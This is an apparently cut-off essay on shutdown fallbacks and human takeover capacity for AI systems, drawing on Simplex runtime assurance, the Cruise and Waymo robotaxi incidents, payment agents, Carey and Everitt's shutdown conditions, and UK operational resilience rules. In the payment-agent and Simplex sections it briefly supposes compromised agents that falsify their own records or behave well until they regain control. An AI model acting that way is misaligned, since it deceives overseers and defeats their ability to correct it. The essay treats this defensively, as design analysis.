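The Simplex design suits neural networks because nobody has to understand the advanced controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) treats a neural network, complex software and a human pilot as interchangeable in that role. Its example of a backup is Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground by performing a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. A backup can be this simple because it only has to prevent one kind of accident.

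For self-driving vehicles, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a switch that calculates every position the vehicle could soon reach. If any of them overlaps with an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach, a controller designed to avoid collisions takes over.

In the traditional design, the simple controller then stays in charge permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain the network after it proposes an unsafe action. The case studies included a rover in a field of obstacles and an artificial pancreas. Returning control automatically makes sense if the network makes ordinary mistakes, but it is a bad idea if an intruder may control the system, because the intruder can behave well until it gets control back.

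Engineers do not always have to verify the fallback in advance either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that uses checks while the system runs instead, and proves it safe. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s without collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. This is encouraging for an operator whose only good fallback is another neural network, but the design depends on being able to predict where each command would lead.

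The checks and the fallback must also be fast enough. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), computers that run neural networks usually minimise the average response time rather than the longest one, so delays vary considerably. If the delay in the braking example were occasionally 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, the car would need 70 metres to stop, and a switch that allowed for only 50 would act too late. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) points out that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

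Calculating the recoverable region remains the main difficulty. Engineers can work out simple switching conditions in advance that are quick to check, but according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), these can become too conservative, so that the simple controller takes over when it does not need to. Extending the calculation while the system runs avoids some of these unnecessary takeovers but uses more computing power.

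Language-model agents have no comparable verified region. To calculate one, engineers need the quantities that describe the situation, a rule for how they change, and a fallback with predictable effects. A car's position and speed provide most of this. An agent that negotiates with a supplier by email changes what the supplier expects and what the agent's colleagues do next, and no equation predicts either. No fallback can guarantee to undo a promise that the supplier has already acted on. Engineers can do better for an agent with a narrow task and few permitted actions, because they can list the states in which it might stop.

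### What a car does when it cannot continue

Self-driving cars have a planned stopping state, which the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from SAE J3016, an engineering document that classifies driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, explains that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest level available, and that J3016 is explicitly not meant to define safety.

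Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a standard that a stop must meet to count as one. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* gives the example of a car that might pause in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, while it waits for remote help. He thinks such a car arguably belongs at level 3 of the SAE scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

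### Cruise: the car moved when it should have stayed still

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over to get out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

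Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions and to stay still after others. In this case the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Pulling over protects against other traffic, while staying still protects anyone under the car, so the safe response depended on which danger was present, as with the valves at Fukushima. The car had to determine this with the same sensors and software that had just lost track of the pedestrian, so one failure affected both the driving and the emergency manoeuvre.

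A much simpler software check on the wheels limited the harm. It detected that one was slipping and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check still worked because it did not need to recognise a person.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the Cruise car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision and not move until its software knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone under the car. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reacting to heavy criticism of earlier robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic.

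Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the update would have kept the car still that night. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a little over five million miles, so the estimate depended heavily on simulations and a review of past driving.

The remote staff also failed to pass on what they had seen. One operator later recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side" on connecting. A contractor at the scene photographed evidence that the car had moved after the impact. Yet the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew that night about the dragging. An engineer worked it out from the remote centre's data and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning,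 more than six hours after the crash. Cruise did not pause all its driverless cars until 26 October. Anyone taking over from an AI system needs an account of what it has just done, preferably from a source other than the AI.

### Waymo: the cars stopped and waited for help

Waiting for a human is much less safe when hundreds of cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road, which made already bad traffic worse.

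Waymo later told the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11pm. City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). That is about two stoppages per vehicle, or one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, though some may have happened elsewhere. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stoppages, since Waymo had far fewer vehicles there.

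People had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

The cars' software seems to have worked much as Waymo designed it. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Smith wondered whether the cars had lost their wireless connections or rejected advice from staff, or whether Waymo had mishandled the queue of requests. The power cut disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo's explanation is a backlog of requests. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may tell a car to go while it is stuck behind another that is still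 waiting for an answer.

Outsiders cannot work out how many remote workers would have been enough. Waymo cited trade secrets in refusing to give regulators the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline of the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In March, Waymo also declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car.

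During the blackout, Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Fewer requests mean a shorter queue, but the cars also make more decisions without human help in unusual conditions. When Waymo sought approval for a change to its service, staff at California's regulator also asked for more information about how it would keep riders safe during operational disruptions, and Waymo supplied it in May 2026, according to CPUC (2026).

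A developer that pauses thousands of agents until a person approves their next action could create the same kind of queue. Each pause would be harmless by itself, but the agents would all be waiting for the same few people. One solution is to limit the wait and choose in advance what happens when it ends. A car that has just hit something should stay where it is, while a car that is unsure about a dark traffic light should find somewhere to park. An agent that gets no answer could cancel its task if it hasn't sent anything outside the organization, and otherwise pass the task to a queue that somebody checks.

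### Stopping a payment halfway

Stopping a software agent in the middle of a transaction is like stopping a car in a junction. An opinion article in Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. Someone has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped.

Suppose an agent at a company is paying a supplier's $40,000 invoice. It has to check the invoice against the order, reserve the money, send an instruction to the bank, record the payment in the accounts, and tell the supplier. What the fallback should do depends on where the agent stopped.

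| Last thing the agent did | Possible problem | What the fallback should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked the invoice** | None outside the agent | Check it again and start from there |
| **Reserved the money** | The money is unavailable for other bills | Release it, or continue |
| **Sent the instruction, with no reply yet** | Nobody knows whether the bank has paid | Ask the bank before doing anything else |
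| **Received the bank's confirmation** | The invoice still looks unpaid, so someone may pay it twice | Record the payment |
| **Recorded the payment** | The supplier may chase the bill or delay the goods | Tell the supplier |

The fallback needs a *checkpoint*, a saved record of the task's progress. The company should update it before and after each step, because the most dangerous instructions are those the agent sent but never recorded. Each payment also needs its own reference number. If the fallback resends the instruction with the same number, a bank that checks for duplicates can refuse to pay twice.

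If the agent is compromised, its own record may be false, so a separate program should keep the checkpoints, and staff should compare them with the bank's records. The fallback can safely finish an approved payment after an ordinary outage. But a compromised agent may have approved a fraudulent invoice, so after a compromise the fallback should hold everything the agent approved until someone has checked it.

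A company can also give the agent permissions that expire. If another program must renew the agent's payment permission every ten minutes, the permission lapses when renewals stop, even if the order to stop never reaches the agent. With a spending limit of $20,000 a minute, averaged over the ten minutes, the agent could spend at most $200,000 after its last renewal. Renewing every minute would reduce this to $20,000, but if the renewal program failed, every agent would lose its authority within a minute and many would stop mid-task. The agent should also check the time left before it starts a payment. If the payment takes 30 seconds and the permission expires in 20, the agent should have it renewed first.

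Reversing a payment is a new transaction that may fail. The company can ask for the $40,000 back, but an honest supplier may already have spent it on materials, and a thief will probably have moved it. If several steps need undoing, the order matters. The company should stop the supplier from shipping the goods before trying to recover the money, or it may end up with goods it has not paid for.

Some actions, such as sending confidential records to the wrong person, are irreversible. The best protection is to put the irreversible step as late as possible and require approval just before it. The company could also hold large payments for an hour before sending them to the bank, so that anyone who stops the agent in that time can cancel them. The delay matters little for an ordinary invoice, but it would be unacceptable for an urgent payment to a hospital's oxygen supplier.

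With these precautions, a simple program can either finish or cancel the payment from almost any point where the agent might stop. That gives the payment task something like a small recoverable region, although the agent's other work may have none. The company must still find every system the agent can reach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in August guidance, according to Gulf News, that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the links between agents and the computers running their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes.

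### When being stopped does no harm

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives formal conditions for a system that people can safely shut down. In its model, the AI acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI then stops or carries on. $S=0$ means the AI and any other agents it created have stopped. $U$ measures how good the result is for the human, where zero is neutral. A policy $\pi$, the AI's complete plan of behaviour, is *beneficial* if the expected value of $U$ is at least zero.

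They require three things. *Obedience* means that the AI always stops when the human asks:

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1,$$

where $H=0$ is a request to shut down and "do" means that the condition must hold even if the request comes at a time when the human would not normally make it. *Vigilance* means that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information available, stopping has a better expected result than continuing. Carey and Everitt require the AI to ensure this, for instance by not misleading the human. *Caution* means that being stopped does no expected harm:

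$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0,$$

where $U_{S=0}$ is the result if the AI is stopped.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee a beneficial policy. A vigilant human asks the AI to stop whenever stopping is better, and an obedient AI complies. The expected result is therefore at least as good as if the AI were always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping it has an expected result of at least zero.

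Without caution, an AI could meet both of the other conditions by being indispensable. Suppose we score outcomes for the hypothetical ward's patients relative to how they did before the hospital bought its screening system, which we set at zero. The expected value of leaving the compromised system on is −4, and the value of switching it off, with too few nurses on shift, is −10. The staff are right to leave it on, and the system would stop if they asked, but patients are worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. If a good fallback raises the value of switching off to zero, the staff shut the system down and patients do as well as they did before the purchase.

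Carey and Everitt also examine a weaker test called *non-obstruction*. An AI passes if, roughly, having it is at least as good as shutting it down, even if people's wishes change. They prove that obedience and vigilance are enough to pass, provided these changes in wishes do not make the human less vigilant. An indispensable AI can therefore pass too. A regulator who asked only whether a service was better today with the AI than without it would miss the same problem.

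Whether a shutdown counts as safe depends much on the baseline the hospital compares it with. Almost any shutdown would seem safe compared with a night with no nurses, and hardly any would compared with the ward when the AI is working perfectly. The level of safety before the hospital adopted the AI is a reasonable baseline, but it becomes harder to estimate as the years pass and the patients change.

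Caution also concerns only the average outcome of stopping, so a payment agent could satisfy it if stopping were usually harmless or slightly beneficial but disastrous in the few seconds after it sent an instruction. The Simplex architecture is stricter because its fallback must be able to recover from every state the main controller can enter. Operators whose AI performs an essential function should probably use the stricter test where they can calculate it, and elsewhere consider the worst moment to stop as well as the average one.

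Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that chooses the most rewarding policy among those that meet all three conditions. They admit that it is hard to apply, because caution and vigilance depend on what the human values. If developers could write that down completely, they would have much less need for shutdown instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training an AI to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. They note that simply switching a system off may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work to other agents. Ideally, shutdown would end the AI's influence and return control responsibly to the user.

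The algorithm works only if some policy meets the conditions. A developer can train an agent to finish or cancel its payments cleanly, but training the ward's screening system cannot bring back nurses the hospital no longer employs. In such a service, whether the AI meets the caution condition depends mostly on the operator's fallback.

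## Can people do the work while the AI is off?

An operator that relies on people when the AI is off needs enough staff to do the essential work. They must still know how to do it and be able to work out quickly what the AI has left unfinished. The operator can calculate its capacity from a staff list, but it may discover only when the AI is off that staff no longer have the skills or awareness to take over.

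### How many cases people can handle

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI to decide 12,000 claims a day. It still employs 60 caseworkers, who can decide 2,400 claims a day without the AI (40 each). On a typical day, 1,800 claims are essential because the claimant has no money for food or is about to be evicted. The caseworkers can decide all of these and have time for 600 more.

This works only if caseworkers can find the 1,800 essential claims. If they take claims in order of arrival, they get through a fifth of them, including only about 360 essential ones. Sorting the claims first also takes time. A caseworker who decides 40 claims in an eight-hour day spends 12 minutes on each, so the staff have 7,200 minutes left for sorting if they give up the 600 claims they could decide beyond the essential ones. Spread over 12,000 claims, that is 36 seconds each, which may not be enough if the AI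 used to judge urgency from a long written statement.

The agency could instead ask on the form whether the claimant has money for food, and have an ordinary program flag claims based on the answer. But if the program also flags more than 600 of the 10,200 less urgent claims, or about 6 percent, the caseworkers will have more flagged claims than they can decide. Claimants may also learn which answer gets a quick decision.

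Meanwhile, the backlog grows by 9,600 claims a day and reaches 28,800 after three days. If the AI then returns and can decide 3,000 more claims a day than arrive, it needs 9.6 days to catch up. A three-day outage therefore disrupts the service for almost 13 days. In general, the recovery time is

$$T = \frac{D(\lambda - \mu)}{s},$$

where $D$ is the length of the outage in days, $\lambda$ the number of claims that arrive each day, $\mu$ the number that people can decide, and $s$ the spare daily capacity after the AI returns. Here, each day of outage adds 3.2 days of recovery. If the agency had spare capacity for only 1,000 claims a day, the same backlog would take almost 29 days to clear.

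After a compromise, the agency may also need to recheck old decisions. The AI makes 84,000 decisions a week, so if an intruder had access for a week, all 60 caseworkers would need 35 days to recheck them. They would probably have to settle for checking the largest payments and a sample of the rest.

The agency's safety margin also depends on how fast its caseworkers work. If lack of practice slows them from 40 claims a day to 30, they can decide exactly 1,800, with no time left to sort the claims.

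### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel called adenomas, some of which become cancer. Doctors' performance is often measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021, then switched it on for some days and off for others. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

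The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations as before. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, so they could not tell whether busier doctors were rushing.

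*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics also cite the study's other outcomes as reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is weaker support for the critics than it sounds. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. That is better evidence against a serious loss of skill, although these growths were rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate fall.

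Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of the patients they examined *with* the AI, which is also below the rate before its introduction and is harder to explain. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overestimated the AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But a change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but the later patients were also slightly younger. The data are not enough to show which explanation is right, and the researchers have since described the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

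A longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no such decline. It followed a hospital in Yokohama from 2021 to 2023, where half of the examination rooms had AI. Among 4,712 matched patients, doctors' detection without AI held steady, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered a single hospital, and the team included developers of the AI, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges. The two studies suggest that experienced doctors can use AI for years without becoming worse, but that an operator should not count on this.

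Newer experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, though they last minutes instead of months. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5 for help until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the second experiment, which fixed a flaw in how the first excluded participants, people who had lost the AI solved 71 percent of those three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had never had it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison may partly reflect differences between the people.

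These participants were not professionals, and a short session with a chatbot cannot erase years of training. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which summarises similar trials in mathematics, reading and programming, cautions that the trials do not establish lasting skill loss. They may be more relevant to new recruits, who could start work with the AI and never learn to work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people later did worse alone than their results with AI suggested. The benefits agency should therefore base its figure of 40 claims a day on work done with the AI off.

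### What pilots forget

Researchers have studied pilots for much longer, because airliners have flown on autopilot for most of each journey for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots still flew reasonably well by hand, even though most rarely practised without any assistance.

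The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the route without a significant error. The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but when one altimeter was faulty, five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning.

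Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that people keep a skill by following what the automation does, although the inattentive pilots might already have been worse navigators. The study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it is better evidence of which skills were weak than of why they were weak.

Hand-flying skills can deteriorate too. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, tested 27 long-haul captains, who had made about three landings in the previous month, and 30 short-haul first officers, who had made about 17. Seven of the captains exceeded the limits for a pilot's licence on a manual approach, compared with two of the first officers. The captains had less recent practice, but they were also 20 years older on average and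 flew a much heavier aircraft, which may have contributed to the difference. *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly separated these explanations by testing 126 pilots of both ranks on both kinds of route. Recent practice predicted their accuracy better than total experience did.

Judgement seems to fade faster than memory of routine tasks, which is worrying for the benefits agency because its whole plan depends on caseworkers finding the 1,800 essential claims. They may remember how to enter a payment but no longer notice that a claim is inconsistent, or that a calmly worded one is urgent.

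### Finding out what is going on

Even a skilled person needs time to take over. Research on automated driving measures this as *takeover time*, the time between the car's request for help and the driver's first deliberate action. According to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, average takeover times in published experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels about 54 metres in that time. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 cases, and their average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

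*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies to find what affects how quickly drivers take control from an automated car. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

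An operator should not plan around the average takeover time. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that some drivers take much longer than the mean, and that collisions happen in those unusual cases. It also notes that the analysis measured how soon drivers took over but not how well they drove afterwards, and a driver who takes the wheel within two seconds can still steer the wrong way.

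A driver who looks up can see the road, but a caseworker who takes over from the AI has to find out which claims it had decided but not paid, which claimants it had asked for documents, and what they had replied. If the AI has been compromised, the caseworker has to work this out from the original records. This is likely to take minutes per claim and perhaps hours for the whole office, so the takeover times measured in cars are poor estimates here.

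The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that operators of industrial plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time to prepare.

Bainbridge argued that automation makes the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave people with the rest. People must also take over when the automation fails, which usually happens in abnormal conditions that demand more skill. But they have had less practice than if they did the work every day. She also noticed that the first supervisors of an automated plant had previously run it by hand. Their successors would not have that experience, so a fallback could work well for years and then weaken as the first supervisors retired.

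This gets worse as the AI becomes more reliable, because people do the work themselves less often. Casner told Inside Science that more capable automation pushes the pilot further away from the task. Caseworkers whose AI failed only once every five years would get almost no practice.

Bainbridge's argument needs some adjustment for the benefits agency. If the AI normally passes its hardest claims to caseworkers, they stay in practice with those. During a shutdown, they then have to handle thousands of ordinary claims. Each is easier, but the work requires speed and knowledge of routine rules that they may not have used for years.

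### What would keep people ready, and at what cost

The most direct remedy is regular work without the AI. If each of the agency's 60 caseworkers spent one working day in 20 deciding claims unaided, this would use the time of three full-time staff. Suppose this practice kept each caseworker's unaided speed at 40 claims a day instead of letting it fall to 30. Without it, the agency would need 20 more caseworkers to decide the same 2,400 claims a day when the AI was off, and hiring them would cost much more than the practice.

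The evidence that practice helps is encouraging but indirect. Pilots who had practised recently flew more accurately, and drivers responded faster if they had taken over before. But in Casner's study, pilots who said they had practised strange instrument readings in training handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar faults. When caseworkers practise with the AI off, they may likewise need unfamiliar claims and missing information rather than easy cases.

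Practising without AI can also harm the people the service is for. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure is right, a day without AI means about eight fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 100 examined. In a 2025 letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues still recommend scheduled practice without AI, in simulation as well as routine work. They also want hospitals to audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Practice is easier for the benefits agency, because a caseworker can decide a claim first and compare the result with the AI's before the agency pays.

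Staff need to feel safe practising. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that restrictive policies and fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring discourage pilots from flying by hand. A caseworker who must meet a daily target would have a similar reason to avoid slow, unaided work.

Rotation gives people longer periods of practice. *Flying the Needles* suggests letting long-haul pilots also fly short routes, where they land more often, but it did not test this. The agency could keep one small office that works without the AI and rotate caseworkers through it. This would preserve routine knowledge as well as judgement, but the office would decide fewer claims for the same money, and staff would have to stay trained in both ways of working.

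The simplest way to add capacity is to keep reserve staff. The agency would need 300 caseworkers to decide all 12,000 claims by hand, 240 more than it has. Keeping that many people on the payroll would remove most of the financial reason for using the AI. Keeping a smaller number of former caseworkers on call is more realistic, but they would lose skill too unless the agency paid them to practise.

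Where simpler procedures are acceptable, they could help the most. Suppose 8,000 of the daily claims are renewals, none of them among the 1,800 essential claims, and an ordinary program can extend each payment for a month at the old rate. If 3 percent of these payments are too high by an average of $400, the agency overpays $96,000 a day until it can check them. The table compares this with changes in staffing for the same three-day outage.

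| Change | Claims people can decide beyond the essential 1,800 | Backlog added each day | Days to clear after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 600 | 9,600 | 9.6 |
| **Caseworkers slow to 30 claims a day** | 0 | 10,200 | 10.2 |
| **20 trained reserve staff** | 1,400 | 8,800 | 8.8 |
| **Automatic renewal** | 600 | 1,600 | 1.6 |

The agency may want both extra staff, who mainly protect the essential claims, and automatic renewal, which mainly reduces the backlog. The backlog figures don't include the later checks on renewed claims, which could take weeks. A hospital has less room for a shortcut like automatic renewal because it cannot repeat last month's treatment for every patient and correct the mistakes later.

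### Proving it before deployment

One proposal from the AI safety community would require operators to show that their staff can run the operation for 72 hours without AI and keep errors within an agreed limit. Operators would measure how long staff took to regain safe control, how many mistakes they made, and how many had practised. The proposal is mainly about chemical plants and rests on a hypothetical exercise there, so nobody yet knows what such a rule would cost or how many operators would pass.

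Requiring this proof before deployment helps because the operator can still keep the staff it would otherwise let go. But it also makes the test too easy. Before it buys the AI, the benefits agency has about 300 caseworkers who decide claims by hand every day, and they would pass comfortably. The test is informative only if the 60 who will remain do it alone, with the forms and computer systems they will have after the change. Even then, those 60 will have just come from years of manual work, so the agency would need to repeat the test as they leave and as recruits arrive who have never decided a claim without the AI.

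A limit of 72 hours is also somewhat arbitrary. The agency could pass by deciding every essential claim for three days while leaving 28,800 other people waiting. Some of their claims would become essential as their savings ran out. If a tenth did so before the AI returned, the caseworkers would have 2,880 more essential claims, more than they can decide in a day.

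## How is the continuity of an essential function specified?

A rule that staff must cope without AI for 72 hours is of little use until the operator has written down which work must continue, to what standard, and how long it may stop. UK financial regulators have required banks and insurers to do this for their main services since 2022. With a few additions, the regulators' method suits a bank that uses AI to screen customers' transfers for fraud, although they did not design it for AI.

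### Impact tolerances

The method dates from *Operational resilience* (2021), a response by the Bank of England and two regulators to consultations on a stronger framework. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects their customers. Both require a firm to identify its *important business services*, those whose disruption could do serious harm, and to set an *impact tolerance* for each.

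The FCA (2021) defines an impact tolerance as the most disruption a service can suffer before further disruption could cause "intolerable harm" to clients or endanger the financial system. The PRA's *Operational Resilience Requirements* set the limit where disruption would first threaten the firm's soundness or, for the largest groups, the stability of the UK financial system. A bank can therefore have two limits for one service. The PRA gives the example of a firm that holds securities for asset managers. After six hours of disruption, its customers risk harm because they cannot settle trades, and after eight, the damage to its reputation threatens the firm. The firm can concentrate on meeting the six-hour limit.

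Every impact tolerance must include a time, which corresponds to the maximum tolerable interruption. A firm can add other measures, such as the share of normal capacity it must maintain, which correspond to the minimum service level. The PRA suggests finding the limit by imagining the service unavailable for some period, judging the harm, and then considering a longer period. Firms should ignore the cause of the disruption and its likelihood, because a customer who cannot pay a bill faces the same harm whether the cause is a flood or a deliberate shutdown. This makes the method easier to use for AI, since a bank can set the limit without agreeing on how likely a model is to go wrong. The probability of compromise still matters to the shutdown threshold.

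The limit also applies to each disruption separately. A bank that lost its screening for 29 minutes every day could still meet a 30-minute limit, though its supervisors would probably object to the repeated disruptions. An operator whose detector often shuts the AI down by mistake should therefore also limit the total interruption time per month.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. DORA also calls for firms to analyse their impact tolerance, but it concentrates on computer systems and is more prescriptive. For each function, a firm must set a recovery time objective (how soon it must work again) and a recovery point objective (how much recent data it may lose). The firm must set these so that it meets agreed service levels even in "extreme scenarios", whereas the PRA asks firms to stay within their limits in severe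 but plausible scenarios.

### A first draft for fraud screening

Customers use the bank's transfers, not its fraud screening, so the PRA would not want the bank to list the screening alone as an important business service. But the screening would count as part of one. In the PRA's example, a trade cannot go ahead without clearance from the risk department, so the clearance process must be resilient too. The same applies to the AI's screening when a transfer has to wait for its approval.

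Suppose customers make 1,000 transfers a minute at the bank's busiest time. About 800 are small payments to people they have paid before. The other 200, where theft would do the most harm, are large or go to someone new. The bank's first draft might look like this.

| Part of the specification | First draft |
|---|---|
| **Essential function** | Stop large thefts before the money leaves, and let honest transfers through |
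| **Minimum service level** | Screen the 200 riskier transfers a minute, each within one minute; catch at least 80% of test frauds; wrongly hold at most 2% of honest transfers |
| **Maximum tolerable interruption** | 30 minutes |
| **Dependencies** | The developer's servers, the internet connection, customers' payment histories, the staff login system and 12 reviewers |
| **Triggers** | No decisions from the AI for two minutes; at least 15% of test frauds missed; evidence of compromise that passes the shutdown threshold; a withdrawal notice from the developer |
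| **Who may decide** | The head of fraud, after a call with the heads of technology and legal affairs |
| **Fallback** | Fixed rules on the bank's own computers, with 24 reviewers |
| **Conditions for return** | The bank has removed the cause, brought the AI back in stages, and checked the work done meanwhile |

The bank uses the PRA's method to arrive at 30 minutes. If it holds the riskier transfers while the screening is down, 2,000 customers are waiting after ten minutes, which the bank considers tolerable. After 30 minutes, 6,000 are waiting, and some home buyers are about to miss the deadline for completing their purchase. If the bank instead lets transfers through unscreened, thieves who noticed might steal $50,000 a minute, or $1.5 million in half an hour. The bank's board considers the two outcomes about equally bad. The bank uses a single clock for both because it will probably let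 transfers through until it notices the fault, then hold them.

This assumes the busiest time. At three in the morning, both kinds of harm would build up more slowly, so a limit based on a quiet night would be far too long for a Friday afternoon. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* tells firms to allow for changes in demand and make sure the limit is appropriate at peak demand.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how often the screening wrongly holds a transfer. If the AI wrongly holds 0.2 percent of 1,000 transfers a minute, reviewers receive 120 an hour. At six minutes each, that keeps 12 people busy. If the cruder fixed rules wrongly hold 2 percent of the 200 riskier transfers a minute, reviewers receive 240 an hour, so the bank needs 24 people. The extra 12 work in other departments and must log in when the fallback starts. The bank has to train them and keep their access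 working, which a specification can easily leave out.

The list of dependencies should cover the fallback as well as the AI. The fixed rules need a record of whom each customer has paid before, and sharing the AI's payment histories would risk a common-cause failure. The bank could save a separate copy of the histories every night. Someone a customer first paid that morning would still count as new, but this only means a little extra checking. The login system is harder to duplicate, because the reviewers need it whichever system is screening.

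The PRA holds the bank responsible for staying within its limit even if a supplier causes the failure. The EU's DORA technical standards similarly require a firm to plan for the failure of technology suppliers that support its critical functions, and for cases where its first choice of recovery isn't feasible. A developer's contractual promise of 99.9 percent availability would not by itself meet either requirement.

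### A limit on being wrong

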